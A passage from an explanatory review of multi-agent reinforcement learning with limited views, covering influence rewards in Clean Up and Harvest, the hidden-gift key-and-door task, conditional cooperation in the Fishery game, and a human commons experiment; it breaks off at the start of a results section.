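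The visible-actions comparison is good evidence that the extra information alone does not explain the gain. It doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of the influence reward, though. After tuning, the visible-actions agents had a bonus for acting randomly that was about seven times as large, and the influence version had more settings to tune, such as the weight of the influence reward and how gradually to phase it in. However, the influence agents kept their advantage when Jaques and colleagues compared the five best settings of each version.

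For Harvest, they also dropped every seed in which one agent had failed to learn to collect apples. Such a group can score very well because one fewer agent is depleting the apples. When they multiplied the collective return by equality, the influence agents still scored higher.

### When only influence over visible agents counts

The basic version needs access to other agents' networks to compute what they would have done if an agent had acted differently. In the decentralized version, each agent learns to predict the others' next actions from its own view and everyone's previous actions. It estimates its influence by changing its own action in the input and comparing the predictions. Every agent can influence every other because the influence is measured one step later.

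In this version, k earns the reward only for influencing agents inside its own window, whereas in the basic version influence over distant agents also counted. Jaques and colleagues added the restriction because predictions about visible agents are more accurate, and they note that it may encourage agents to stay close together. Under the restriction, an agent in the orchard earns nothing for signaling to a cleaner outside its window, even though that cleaner may need the information most.

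The restriction limits only the reward. Each agent still received the latest actions of all the others, whether or not those agents were in view. The decentralized agents did about twice as well as the basic ones in Clean Up but only about half as well in Harvest. The two versions also differ in who can influence whom and in how they estimate influence, so these results don't isolate the effect of the restriction. In both games, the decentralized agents beat agents that learned to make the same predictions but received no reward for influence.

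### Later tests and extensions

Later results in these games are less encouraging. Xiang, Cross and colleagues (2023), in *From Centralized to Self-Supervised*, trained groups of five agents with 15 × 15 windows and rewarded all of them for influencing agents in view. In Clean Up, these agents did only marginally better than standard agents, and about as well as agents with a curiosity reward, which is given for encountering things the agent failed to predict. Jaques and colleagues did not make this comparison, so part of their gain might also come from having any extra reward that changes how agents explore. In Harvest, the influence reward made no substantial difference.

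But Xiang and colleagues trained for at most one million steps. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2021), which used the influence reward as a baseline in both games, states that this reward typically needs 100 million training steps. In the original experiments, the weight of the influence reward rose gradually over at least 20 million steps. Xiang and colleagues' test may therefore have been too short to show most of the benefit.

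Kong, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games*, found that the influence reward hardly raised the collective return in their version of Clean Up, again with five seeds. They had changed the game considerably. Four agents played on an 8 × 8 map, where less of the map may be out of their sight, and had to walk onto waste to remove it. Heemskerk (2020), in *Social curiosity in deep multi-agent reinforcement learning*, tried several models with and without intrinsic rewards in Clean Up and Harvest, using a different learning algorithm, PPO, without tuning, and found no conclusive evidence that such rewards changed the outcome. The public code for the games doesn't settle the matter either, since the notes in timf34's copy of *Sequential Social Dilemma Games* show only untuned PPO results and list the original algorithm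 as untested.

The general idea that agents can signal by moving has better support. *Multi-Agent Curricula and Emergent Implicit Signaling* (2021) describes pursuers that learned, through a series of increasingly hard tasks, to catch a faster evader. On average, their positions conveyed up to 0.375 bits of information per step to teammates, compared with at most 0.15 bits under competing training methods. The study used the influence measure only to detect these signals, so agents can learn to signal without being rewarded for influence.

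Work from 2025 and 2026 has mostly modified the reward. Kölle, Tochtermann and colleagues (2025), in *PIMAEX*, drew on influence and curiosity rewards to encourage groups to explore, and *Wanting to be Understood* (2025) adds a reward for being influenced. A more basic problem is that influence can be harmful. An agent that blocks a corridor changes what its neighbors do, just as an agent that leads them to apples does. Jaques and colleagues acknowledged this risk, and Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, point out that agents are rewarded for influence whether or not anyone benefits.

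Several newer methods therefore reward only useful influence. *CARGO* (2026), a method for cooperative driving, weights influence on another vehicle's next action by that action's value to the team. *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026) uses a cooking game and rewards actions that make a teammate more likely to follow up usefully. In that game, a plain bonus for each handoff gave erratic results because agents could collect it by passing items back and forth.

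*MAGIC* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured what such a filter adds. Its agents earn a reward for changing their teammates' situation over the next few steps, and the filter shrinks that reward when the team's prospects get worse. On three maps of a StarCraft benchmark with partial observability, teams won 88.8% of battles with the full method, 84.4% without the filter and 75.6% with no influence reward. In a predator–prey task, the return was 57.6 with the full method, 47.3 without the filter and 41.8 when the reward counted only effects on the next step.

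These results support rewarding influence in teams with a shared goal. The same filter would be harder to use in Clean Up, because Yu and colleagues compute it during training from the full state and a common team reward. An independent learner in Clean Up sees only its own window and is rewarded only for the apples it collects, so a signal that helps a distant cleaner may not change the learner's observations or reward.

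## Help that the recipient cannot see

In Clean Up, players in the orchard often benefit from cleaners they cannot see. Malenfant and Richards (2025) call such help a "hidden gift" in *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning*. They built a small gridworld in which a group cannot fully succeed without it, and named it the Manitokan task after effigies where Plains Indigenous nations of North America left goods for others to use. They based the task on a common single-agent one, finding a key and opening a door, which Malenfant had already adapted for several agents in *Mācistan* (2024).

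### One key for two doors

Two agents share a map of 4 × 4 cells with two locked doors and a single key. The program places all of them at random at the start of each episode. The rules are:

- An agent can step forward, turn left, turn right, pick up the key, drop the key or open a door. Dropping and opening are possible only while it holds the key.
- Each agent has its own door. The doors look the same, and a door disappears once its owner opens it.
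- Opening its door pays an agent 0.5 immediately.
- When both doors are open, each agent receives another 1.0 and the episode ends. Otherwise it ends after 150 steps.

Each agent sees the 3 × 3 block of cells around it, which on average covers 39% of the map. An agent that finds the key on the floor cannot tell by looking whether the other agent left it there or nobody has touched it yet.

An agent that has opened its door has no further use for the key and loses nothing by dropping it, so this is not a social dilemma. If its partner then uses the key, both finish with 1.5. If the agent keeps the key, it finishes with 0.5 and its partner with nothing. The only risk is dropping the key too early, because the agent may then never open its own door.

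The partner may sometimes see the other agent drop the key, because two agents in random cells of this map are inside each other's windows 35% of the time. An agent with memory might also notice that a door has disappeared. However, a partner who is out of view receives no notice of the drop.

### A success and a failure, step by step

Here is how a successful episode might go. The step numbers are invented, but the rewards follow the rules.

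| Step | Event | Agent 1 receives | Agent 2 receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Agent 1 picks up the key | 0 | 0 |
| 15 | Agent 1 opens its door | 0.5 | 0 |
| 17 | Agent 1 drops the key and walks away | 0 | 0 |
| 30 | Agent 2 finds the key and picks it up | 0 | 0 |
| 42 | Agent 2 opens its door | 1.0 | 1.5 |

Agent 1 receives no reward for dropping the key until 25 steps later. With γ = 0.99, the reward of 1.0 is worth 0.78 at the time of the drop. Agent 1 takes about two dozen other actions in between, perhaps turning around in a corner, and it cannot tell from this one episode that the drop mattered and the turning did not. Working out which earlier actions led to a reward is called credit assignment. *Agent-Time Attention for Sparse Rewards Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (She, Gupta and Kochenderfer) points out that delayed team rewards make this harder, because credit has to be divided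 among agents as well as over time.

In one episode, agent 2 finds a key that agent 1 dropped and opens a door, earning a reward of 1.5. In another, agent 2 reaches the key first, and the same actions earn only 0.5 at that moment. If agent 2 didn't see agent 1 drop the key, it has little information to explain the difference.

Suppose agent 1 keeps the key after step 15. Agent 2 searches for the remaining 135 steps without finding it, and the episode ends with 0.5 for agent 1 and 0 for agent 2. Agent 1 gets no sign that keeping the key reduced its reward by 1.0. Agent 2 may have searched well, but it gets no reward to reinforce searching. If agent 1 had dropped the key at step 12, before opening its door, agent 2 might have used the key and kept it. Agent 1 would then have earned nothing, and a learner that confuses early drops with late ones may learn never to drop the key.

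The value of a well-timed drop also depends on the partner's skill. If the partner uses the key with probability q, and takes 25 steps when it does, the drop is worth 0.78q. That is 0.016 with a beginner who succeeds 2% of the time, and 0.62 with a partner who succeeds 80% of the time. The partner is learning too, so this value keeps changing even though the rules stay the same. *Reinforcing the World's Edge* (Malenfant, 2026) analyzes the general problem.

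### Which agents learned to leave the key

Malenfant and Richards ran each of nine algorithms ten times. Each run used 32 parallel copies of the game, with 10,000 episodes per copy. Most of the algorithms use a critic, a network whose estimate of future reward is used to help judge whether an action turned out better than expected.

| Algorithm | How it learns | Key drops by the end |
|---|---|---|
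| VDN, QMIX, QTRAN | Combines the agents' value estimates into one for the team | None |
| MAVEN | Explores more thoroughly | None |
| COMA | A shared critic compares each action with its alternatives | Very few |
| MAPPO | A shared critic, and a limit on how much one update changes the policy | Almost none |
| SAF | Agents communicate and draw on several policies | Almost none |
| IPPO | Like MAPPO, but each agent learns separately | Rose for one agent as they fell for the other |
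| Policy gradient | Makes an action more likely when it turns out better than the critic expected | Very few |

Agents trained with any of the nine methods opened both doors less often than agents acting at random. The scores appear only as curves, on an axis marked up to 6%, so even the random agents rarely succeeded. They could still beat trained agents because they sometimes dropped the key where the other agent could find it. MAPPO, IPPO and SAF agents learned to open their own doors, but MAPPO and SAF agents then hardly ever dropped the key. With COMA, VDN, QMIX and QTRAN, even the individual rewards collapsed. Malenfant and Richards suspect that when agents share value estimates, noise from the agent that earns nothing obscures what the other has learned.

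They then gave more information to four kinds of agents: COMA, MAPPO, QMIX and policy gradient. Telling each agent whether its door was open and whether it held the key should have helped it distinguish early drops from late ones, but all four kinds still did no better than random. When each agent was told its own last action, the policy-gradient agents succeeded much more often than random agents, although their success rate, plotted on an axis marked up to 50%, varied a lot. The other three kinds still failed.

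These agents had recurrent memory, but it stored only what they observed. An agent picks its action at random according to its policy's probabilities, so without its last action as an input, it has to infer what it did from changes in its window. The critic of the policy-gradient agents had no memory at all, so its input was the same whether the agent had just dropped a key on the floor or just found one there. Adding the last action distinguishes the two cases, which probably explains much of the improvement, though Malenfant and Richards did not test this directly.

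Longer histories were not consistently better. Agents that received their last two or four actions did worse than those that received one, and agents that received eight or sixteen did about as well as those that received one. Shuffling the eight actions reduced success almost to zero.

The successful policy-gradient agents may not have been independent learners, although Malenfant and Richards first summarized these results as a success for independent agents and a failure for multi-agent algorithms. They list separate critics but a joint policy network for these agents. If the two agents did share that network, whatever one learned about dropping the key was immediately available to the other. IPPO agents had fully separate networks, and they failed even with action history. COMA is the method most similar to the successful one, so its failure is the best evidence that a shared critic does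 harm here. MAPPO and IPPO are both based on PPO and may fail for another reason, such as PPO's limit on the size of updates, but the cause is unresolved.

### The correction term

To make success more reliable, Malenfant and Richards split agent i's expected return into an individual part and a collective part, J(θᵢ) = J_d(θᵢ) + J_c(θᵢ), where θᵢ stands for the parameters of its network. Once agent i has opened its door and dropped the key, the collective part depends on what agent j does, and agent j's policy changes with every update. An ordinary policy gradient ignores these changes. The corrected version is

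∇ᵢJ(θᵢ) = E[Q(oᵢ, aᵢ) ∇ᵢ log πᵢ(aᵢ | oᵢ) + ∇ᵢ∇ⱼJ_c(θⱼ) Ψ],

where ∇ᵢ is the derivative with respect to agent i's parameters and Q is the expected return after action aᵢ. The first term is the ordinary gradient. The second describes how the collective return responds when both agents' parameters change, scaled by Ψ, which is 1 divided by the expected log-probability of the final action.

The derivation goes as follows:

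- Estimate the collective return by weighting the collective reward with the log-probability of the other agent's final action.
- Differentiate this estimate, assuming that the two policies are statistically independent.
- Divide by the expected log-probability, which leaves an estimate of how the collective reward changes as the agents learn.
- Insert this estimate where the standard derivation has the derivative of the reward, which is normally zero.

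Because both agents receive the same collective reward, Malenfant and Richards also tried a version called self-correction, in which each agent uses only its own policy and parameters. The program computes a separate gradient for the collective reward, divides it by the log-probability of the agent's last action, and adds the result to the ordinary update. The collective reward therefore gets more weight when the agent is more certain of that action. The division multiplies the size of the gradient by 1.4 if the action had a probability of 0.5, and by 9.5 if the probability was 0.9.

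The experiments are more convincing than the derivation, which is better read as a heuristic than as a proof that ordinary policy gradients are wrong. The collective reward is always 1.0, and only the chance of getting it depends on the partner. The definition of Ψ also changed between versions, and the 2025 definition divides by the gradient of the log-probability.

In runs of 26,000 episodes, policy-gradient agents with action history reached fairly high success rates with or without a correction, but the uncorrected agents' results varied widely, with steep spikes. A bonus for keeping the policy random helped only in the earliest episodes. The correction based on the partner's policy made success somewhat steadier, and self-correction made it steadiest. When only one of the two agents used self-correction, success was still steadier than without correction, but it came later and was lower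 than when both used it.

Malenfant and Richards also compared self-correction with LOLA, an older method in which an agent anticipates how its partner will learn. Two tuned versions of LOLA reached a similar median success rate but were less stable, and their median over the whole run was lower than that of uncorrected agents. Unlike LOLA, self-correction doesn't require access to the partner's policy, but it does require knowing which part of the reward is collective.

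Reversing the sign of the self-correction term made agents compete for the key and avoid dropping it. This is good evidence that the term promotes cooperation and does more than reduce noise. The term's value also correlated with the success rate at 0.996, but that is weaker evidence because the program computes the term from the collective reward, which agents receive only when they succeed. Self-correction gives the collective reward extra weight, so raising that reward above 1.0 might have a similar effect, but Malenfant and Richards do not report testing this.

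### Hidden help or rare rewards?

The agents might fail because the gift is hidden, because rewards are rare and delayed, or both. In one test, a single agent had one key and one door. DQN, which learns values, never settled above 50% success even after extensive tuning, and policy-gradient methods did better. VDN, QMIX and QTRAN also learn values, so rare rewards may have held them back before any sharing was needed. That explanation works less well for MAPPO and IPPO agents, which learned to open their own doors in the two-agent task.

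Malenfant and Richards also changed the rewards for policy-gradient agents that knew their last action:

| Change | Effect on joint success |
|---|---|
| A reward of 1 for the first drop after opening one's door | Rose faster |
| A penalty for each step of holding the key after opening one's door | Agents seemed to avoid the key |
| Random smaller rewards that shrank over time | Fell sharply |
| Individual rewards only | Disappeared |
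| Collective reward only | Fell sharply |

When the helper is rewarded directly for dropping the key, it no longer has to wait for a reward, so the faster learning suggests that the delay is part of the problem. But the agents still struggled, since the partner also has to find the key and reach its door. The collective reward alone was not enough because agents learn what the key is for from their individual rewards. Adding rewards unrelated to the task didn't help.

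None of these tests made the drop visible to the partner, so the effect of hiding it remains unknown. The recipient should pick up the key and open its door whether or not it knows the key was a gift. The only change that rescued any agents showed them their own actions, not their partner's. This suggests that the helper's difficulty connecting its own drop with the later reward matters more than the recipient's ignorance of the drop. Seeing the drop could still help the recipient predict the extra reward of 1.0 and make its learning less noisy.

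A direct test would be to show both agents the whole map, with and without the reward for dropping the key. If they still failed under full view with the original rewards, hiding the gift could not be the main cause of the failure. One could also keep the gift hidden and try a method such as *TAR2* (2025), which redistributes a rare team reward over agents and time steps. Malenfant and Richards did not test it.

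The successful agents also depended on a fixed order of moves. In the main experiments, the same agent always moved first. When the first mover alternated between episodes, the agents succeeded much less often, and when it was random, they almost never succeeded. The agents may have learned who usually gets the key first, much as the simulated teams with four targets settled into fixed roles.

A larger game from the same laboratory gave a similar result. Nguyen, Malenfant and Richards (2025), in *Emergent Reciprocity Through Temporal Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained four MAPPO agents for 7,000 episodes on a 30 × 30 map with a different type of berry in each quarter. Agents earned more for collecting several types and could leave berries for others in the middle. They learned to keep their berries and almost never drop them. But each agent was rewarded only for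 its own collection, so leaving berries benefited an agent only if others did the same. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether hidden help or delayed rewards caused the failure.

Language models can be told the payoffs, so they don't need to learn them from rare rewards. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) uses a text game in which an agent can pay to uncover a danger to another agent. GPT-5.6 Sol never paid when its share of the benefit was just below the cost and always paid when it was just above. Fable 5 paid in 98% of cases where paying left it worse off, although it understood the payoffs perfectly.

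## Two fishers who cannot see across the lake

An agent in the key-and-door game loses nothing by dropping its key. But most help requires the helper to give something up, so a selfish agent needs a reason to keep helping. Reciprocity can provide one. The classic example is tit-for-tat, a strategy for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move. A partner who defects therefore faces defection until it cooperates again.

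An agent can copy its partner's last act only if it saw that act. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Consequentialist Conditional Cooperation in Social Dilemmas with Imperfect Information*, point out that the agent must also understand what the act leads to. In a gridworld, three steps east may help someone, harm someone or do neither. They built a gridworld called Fishery, in which partners never see each other, and designed a strategy that can still reciprocate under those conditions.

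### Public and private signals

Economists had already studied this problem in cartels, where each firm promises to limit production so that prices stay high. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) models a cartel whose members cannot observe one another's output. They see only the market price, which falls both when a firm overproduces and when demand is weak. The firms therefore agree on a trigger price. Whenever the market price drops below it, they all spend a fixed period producing as much as they would without a cartel, then limit production again.

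Suppose, for example, that overproducing for a week earns a firm an extra $1 million but raises the chance of such a price war from 2.5% to 12.5%. If a price war costs the firm $12 million, the added risk costs it $1.2 million on average, so it does better to keep its promise.

Weak demand alone sometimes pushes the price below the trigger. In Green and Porter's equilibrium, no firm ever cheats, and all the firms know this, but they still carry out the price war. If they overlooked low prices because they trusted one another, each firm could overproduce without risk and would start doing so. In an example with figures close to those estimated for American rail freight in the 1880s, a price war has a 2.5% chance of breaking out each week and lasts ten weeks. Such a cartel keeps prices high in 80% of weeks and spends the other 20% in price wars.

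The market price is a public signal that all the firms observe, so they start and end each price war together. Each fisher's catch is a private signal, so if one retaliates after a poor catch, the partner doesn't know about the catch and may mistake the retaliation for selfishness.

Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin (1994), in *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information*, proved that sufficiently patient players with a public signal can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each of them at least what it could secure alone, under certain conditions, mainly that the signal can distinguish one player's deviations from another's. For any two players, there must be some way of playing the game from which no deviation by one produces the same probabilities of public outcomes as a deviation by the other. Otherwise the players may know that someone deviated but not whom to punish. In the cartel,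 the price falls in the same way whichever firm overproduces, so the firms can only punish everyone. Two fishers each have only one partner to suspect, but the theorem does not cover them because their catches are private signals.

### The rules of Fishery

Two agents live on opposite shores of a lake. Each shore is a 5 × 5 grid, and each agent sees all of its own shore but none of the other. Fish appear at random on both sides and swim across. They start young and become mature if they reach the middle of the lake. An agent catches a fish by walking over it and receives a reward of 1 for a young fish or 3 for a mature one.

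An agent that lets a young fish pass gives up 1 so that its partner can earn 3. Suppose that one fish appears on each side, and that the agents catch every fish they want. The agent's reward is then:

| | Partner lets its young fish pass | Partner catches its young fish |
|---|---|---|
| Agent lets its young fish pass | 3 | 0 |
| Agent catches its young fish | 4 | 1 |

Catching the young fish raises an agent's reward by 1 whatever its partner does, but both agents get 3 if they both refrain and only 1 if neither does. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, with both greed and fear as motives to defect.

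Each mature fish that arrives is one the partner didn't catch, so a fisher can infer something about the partner's conduct from these fish. A lack of mature fish is harder to interpret, because the partner may have eaten them young or few may have appeared in the first place.

### Using one's own reward as evidence

In principle, an agent could use everything it has observed to work out the probability that its partner is cooperating. Peysakhovich and Lerer consider this too hard to compute in many games and use the agent's average reward instead. They call the strategy consequentialist conditional cooperation because it responds only to consequences.

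The agent needs two policies. It learns the selfish one by training on its own reward and the cooperative one by training on the sum of both agents' rewards. During the game, it keeps track of its average reward per step. It follows the cooperative policy while this average is above a threshold T and the selfish policy otherwise. The threshold is

T = (1 − α)ρ_CC + αρ_CD,

where ρ_CC is the agent's long-run reward per step when both cooperate, and ρ_CD is its reward per step when it cooperates and the partner defects. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how lenient the agent is.

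Here is an example with invented rates. Both agents earn 0.15 per step if both cooperate and 0.06 if both defect. If only one cooperates, it earns 0.03 and the defector earns 0.18. With α = 0.25, the threshold is 0.75 × 0.15 + 0.25 × 0.03 = 0.12. Ignoring chance, a game in which the partner defects for 200 steps goes like this:

| Steps | Partner | Agent | Agent's reward per step | Its average at the end |
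|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–400 | Cooperates | Cooperates | 0.15 | 0.150 |
| 401–534 | Defects | Cooperates | 0.03 | 0.120 |
| 535–600 | Defects | Defects | 0.06 | 0.113 |
| 601–668 | Cooperates | Defects | 0.18 | 0.120 |
| From 669 | Cooperates | Cooperates | 0.15 | Rises toward 0.150 |

The partner gains about 4 in total while it exploits the agent. It then loses about 6 during mutual defection and another 8 while it waits for the agent to cooperate again, so defecting leaves it about 10 worse off. A partner could shorten the wait by giving the agent extra reward, which Peysakhovich and Lerer call "giving flowers to apologize".

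The agent took 134 steps to respond because its average still included the 400 steps in which its partner had cooperated. In general, a partner that has cooperated for t steps can defect for about tα/(1 − α) steps before the average reaches the threshold. With α = 0.25, this is a third of t, so after 4,000 steps of cooperation the partner could defect for more than 1,300 steps.

A partner can also cheat a little all the time. If it defects in slightly less than a fraction α of steps and the rates average out, the agent's average never falls to T. With α = 0.25, the partner would earn almost 0.1575 per step, compared with 0.15 for always cooperating.

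### Two long-run guarantees

Peysakhovich and Lerer proved two results about games that go on forever:

- If the partner always follows the cooperative policy, both agents' average rewards converge to what they earn under mutual cooperation.
- If the partner's policy keeps the agent's long-run average below T, the partner's own long-run average is no higher than under mutual defection, which is less than it would earn by cooperating.

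The proof of the first result assumes that a cooperating partner lets the agent earn at least ρ_CC on average, even if the agent itself sometimes behaves selfishly. Because ρ_CC is greater than T, the agent's total reward eventually exceeds the threshold total by an arbitrarily large margin. Once the margin is large enough, bad luck will almost certainly never bring the total back below the threshold, and the agent cooperates from then on. Early bad luck can therefore cause only a limited number of mistaken punishments.

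The second result follows because an agent whose average settles below T eventually follows the selfish policy at every step. The two selfish policies are assumed to form a Nash equilibrium, in which neither agent can gain by changing its policy alone. The partner can then earn no more than it would under mutual defection.

Both proofs assume that the long-run reward rate for any pair of policies is the same wherever the game starts, a property called reward ergodicity. New fish keep appearing in Fishery, so an early mistake does no permanent damage. Commons Harvest would violate the assumption, because a patch that has lost its last apple never recovers. Peysakhovich and Lerer also assume that any two cooperative policies work well together. If there were several incompatible ways to cooperate, a cooperative partner following a different convention could look like a defector.

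The guarantees do not cover a partner that cheats so little that the agent's average stays above T, or one that is willing to hurt itself to hurt the agent. They also do not ensure that two agents using the strategy will cooperate with each other. With the invented rates, if both averages fall below 0.12 at the same time, both agents switch to defecting and earn 0.06 per step, and neither average can return to the threshold unless the agents get very lucky.

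### The tournament

Real games often end before the averages have settled, so Peysakhovich and Lerer used a threshold that changes at every step. During a game, the program simulates 32 games between two cooperators and 32 between a cooperator and a defector. In the formula for T, it replaces ρ_CC with a low percentile of the cooperators' total rewards up to that step, and ρ_CD with the exploited cooperators' average total. The agent then compares its own total with this threshold. With the tenth percentile and α = 0.05, cooperators' totals mostly stayed above the threshold when their partners cooperated and soon fell below it when their partners defected.

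Peysakhovich and Lerer trained 50 pairs of agents under the selfish and cooperative reward schemes for 40,000 games. The policies had no memory. Methods that also estimate future reward failed to learn cooperation, perhaps because an agent can see the same thing after eating a young fish as after letting it swim away. The critics in the key-and-door game may have had a similar problem.

In 22 matchups against pure cooperators and pure defectors, the conditional agents kept cooperating with the cooperators and quickly limited their losses to the defectors. A tournament followed, with games of 1,000 steps between randomly drawn policies that had never trained together. Peysakhovich and Lerer report how well each strategy does with a copy of itself, how much worse it does against a defector than a defector would, and how much its partner gains by cooperating instead of defecting. The scores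 against a defector in this table follow from those figures:

| Strategy | Score with a copy of itself | Score against a defector | Partner's gain from cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 141 | 28 | −31 |
| Always defects | 64 | 64 | −34 |
| Conditional cooperation | 125 | 61 | 64 |

An agent gains 31 by defecting against an unconditional cooperator, for a total of 172, but loses 64 by defecting against a conditional one. When its partner defects, a conditional cooperator scores only 3 less than a defector would, while an unconditional cooperator scores 36 less. The unconditional cooperator still earns 28, presumably because some young fish get past the defector.

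Two conditional agents earn an average of 125 each, 16 less than two unconditional cooperators. Both are willing to cooperate, so false alarms are the likely cause. This average could reflect small losses in most games or large losses in a few. For example, the agents would also average 125 if they settled into mutual defection near the start of about a fifth of the games and cooperated throughout the rest.

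The tournament shows that two agents can sustain most of the gains from cooperation without ever seeing each other. Peysakhovich and Lerer did not run a version of Fishery in which the agents could see the whole lake, so we can't tell how much their limited view reduced their rewards.

### False alarms and missed defections

An agent can err by punishing an honest partner after a run of bad luck (a false alarm) or by continuing to cooperate with a defector (a missed defection). Raising α makes false alarms rarer and missed defections more common.

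The invented rates can show how large these errors are. Suppose that an agent that leaves young fish alone catches mature ones at random, on average 5 per 100 steps if its partner cooperates and 1 per 100 steps if its partner defects. At 3 per fish, this gives the rates of 0.15 and 0.03 used above. If the agent has cooperated so far and its partner has either always cooperated or always defected, the chances of misjudging the partner are:

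| Threshold | False alarm at step 100 | Missed defection at step 100 | False alarm at step 1,000 | Missed defection at step 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, α = 0.25 | 44% | 0.4% | 9% | Under 0.1% |
| Fixed, α = 0.5 | 26% | 2% | 0.2% | Under 0.1% |
| Fixed, α = 0.75 | 12% | 8% | Under 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Tenth percentile, α = 0.05 | 4% | 26% | 6% | Under 0.1% |

At step 100, an agent with α = 0.25 needs more than four mature fish to keep cooperating, but fewer often arrive from an honest partner's side. The percentile threshold requires only two, because honest catches vary so much early on. This keeps false alarms rare, but about a quarter of defectors go unnoticed. By step 1,000, every threshold in the table catches nearly all defectors. With a fixed threshold, more time reduces both errors, while changing α reduces one only by increasing the other. With the percentile threshold, more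 time reduces only missed defections. False alarms persist because the threshold stays just below the tenth percentile of honest totals, so a few honest games fall under it at any step.

False alarms are especially harmful when both agents use the strategy. An agent that punishes by mistake eats young fish, which lowers its partner's catch, possibly below the partner's own threshold. Unprovoked price wars in Green and Porter's cartel end for everyone at the same time, but the fishers have no shared signal to stop punishing.

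Tit-for-tat has a similar weakness, because one mistaken defection can set off a long cycle of retaliation. The Axelrod library's *Overview of past Tournaments* describes two more forgiving variants. Tit-for-two-tats retaliates only after two defections. Generous tit-for-tat forgives each defection with a probability that depends on the payoffs. With the payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0 from the single-fish example, this probability is two thirds. In one tournament, the generous version came second by average score and tit-for-two-tats third. Both require seeing what the partner did, so a fisher who cannot see across the lake cannot use them directly.

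### When harm is rare but large

A fisher with a greedy partner loses a little reward at a time, so its average reward is fairly informative. To test what happens when losses are rarer and larger, Peysakhovich and Lerer used a version of the video game Pong. A player who scores a point gains 1 and the other player loses 2, so the players do best together if nobody scores. In a risky variant, the player who concedes the point has a 10% chance of losing 20 and otherwise loses nothing, so the average loss is still 2.

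Both players see everything in Pong, which allowed a comparison with approximate Markov tit-for-tat, an earlier strategy that requires observing the partner's actions. Whenever the partner departs from the cooperative policy, an agent using this strategy estimates how much the partner stands to gain and adds the amount to a running total. When the total gets too large, the agent behaves selfishly for long enough to cancel out the partner's gains.

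| Game and strategy | Score with a copy of itself | Score against a defector, relative to mutual defection | Partner's gain from cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, judges by own reward | 0 | −4.6 | 3.3 |
| Ordinary, judges by actions | −1.6 | −5.2 | 2.6 |
| Risky, judges by own reward | −0.2 | −12.2 | −5.7 |
| Risky, judges by actions | −3.6 | −3.1 | 2.5 |

In the ordinary game, judging by rewards worked at least as well as watching the partner's actions, and it was simpler to compute. It failed in the risky game, which also lasted 1,000 steps, because a partner gained 5.7 by defecting and the strategy no longer gave the partner a reason to cooperate.

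A rough calculation shows why. In the ordinary game, a pure cooperator finished at about −24 against a defector, which corresponds to conceding 12 points if it scored none itself. In the risky game, the chance of conceding 12 points without a penalty is 0.9¹², or 28%. Until the first penalty, the victim's total is 0, the same as with an honest partner. By the time a penalty arrives, much of the game may be over. The long-run guarantees still hold, but the game is too short for them to help.

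Rare penalties can also make a cooperative partner look like a defector. A player who happens to lose 20 when a cooperator scores by accident will probably start punishing. An agent that watches actions can treat the accident as a small mistake, whatever the penalty.

People also tend to judge by outcomes. Peysakhovich and Lerer cite an experiment in which one person chose between two dice to split some money, one that usually gave an equal split and one that usually gave an unequal split. The other participants could have judged that person by the choice of die, but they relied heavily on how the die landed.

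Peysakhovich and Lerer conclude that agents should combine both kinds of evidence. They can do this in Pong, where they see their partner's actions. If greed in Fishery caused rare but large losses, a fisher would have to wait for those losses to show up in its own catch.

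## Human harvesters who see only six cells around them

Peysakhovich and Lerer programmed their fishers to cooperate conditionally, but many people do so of their own accord. In a public goods experiment by Fischbacher, Gaechter and Fehr, participants stated how much they would contribute for each amount the others might contribute. About half were conditional cooperators, who gave more when others gave more, and about a third gave nothing whatever the others did. *Conditional cooperation* (Thöni and Volk, 2018) combined data from 17 replications, with more than 7,000 observations, and found much the same pattern. Some of this apparent conditional cooperation may be confusion, because about half of players also match the contributions of computer partners, even though no other person benefits.

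Conditional cooperators with a limited view have to guess what the others are doing, and they may guess too generously or too harshly. Janssen (2013), in *The Role of Information in Governing the Commons*, tested this with groups of students who shared a field of tokens that grew back. Unlike the fishers, the students had read the rules, and they could talk to one another before half of the periods.

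### The token field

Five players each steered a dot over a 29 × 29 grid with the arrow keys. At the start of each four-minute period, tokens filled a quarter of the cells, 210 in all. Each was worth 2 cents. A player collected a token by moving onto it and pressing the space bar, so it was possible to walk across tokens without taking them. Every second, each empty cell grew a new token with probability

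p = 0.01 × n/8,

where n is the number of neighboring cells, out of eight, that held a token. An empty cell with four full neighbors takes 200 seconds on average to fill, if nothing around it changes. One with no full neighbors stays empty.

As in Commons Harvest, groups collect more if they wait. If the tokens are scattered at random, the field gains about 1.5 tokens per second when it is a quarter full and 2.0 when it is half full. The best plan is to let the field fill up, then harvest at about the rate of regrowth and take everything just before time runs out. Janssen puts the best possible group total at about 665 tokens. A group that strips the field at a steady pace gets about 50 new tokens on top of the original 210 if it finishes within 60 seconds, and about 125 if it takes 150 seconds.

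Each group kept the same view for all six periods. In full view, players saw every token, every dot and a running count of what each player had collected. In the limited view, everything more than six cells away was black, and players saw another player's count only while that player was within range. If the program measured distance in a straight line, the visible circle held 113 of the 841 cells (13%), or fewer near the edges. Each dot kept the same number throughout, so players could connect what they saw with what someone wrote in the chat.

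Because everyone had the same range, a player who saw nobody could be sure that nobody was watching. If the players stood in random cells, a player would see nobody about 63% of the time.

The groups could exchange text messages for four minutes before each of the first three periods or before each of the last three:

| | Full view | Six-cell view |
|---|---|---|
| No chat, then chat | 5 groups | 6 groups |
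| Chat, then no chat | 4 groups | 7 groups |

The table covers 22 of the 23 groups that took part. Groups could vote to let players fine one another, and Janssen excluded the only group that did, which was a full-view group. According to Janssen, excluding it did not affect the conclusions.

Janssen predicted that players with the limited view would overharvest more slowly, because they would take longer to notice free riders. Janssen also predicted that chat would help equally under both views, since earlier research suggested that it works by creating a group identity and letting people make commitments, neither of which requires seeing what the others do.

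### An early advantage that disappears

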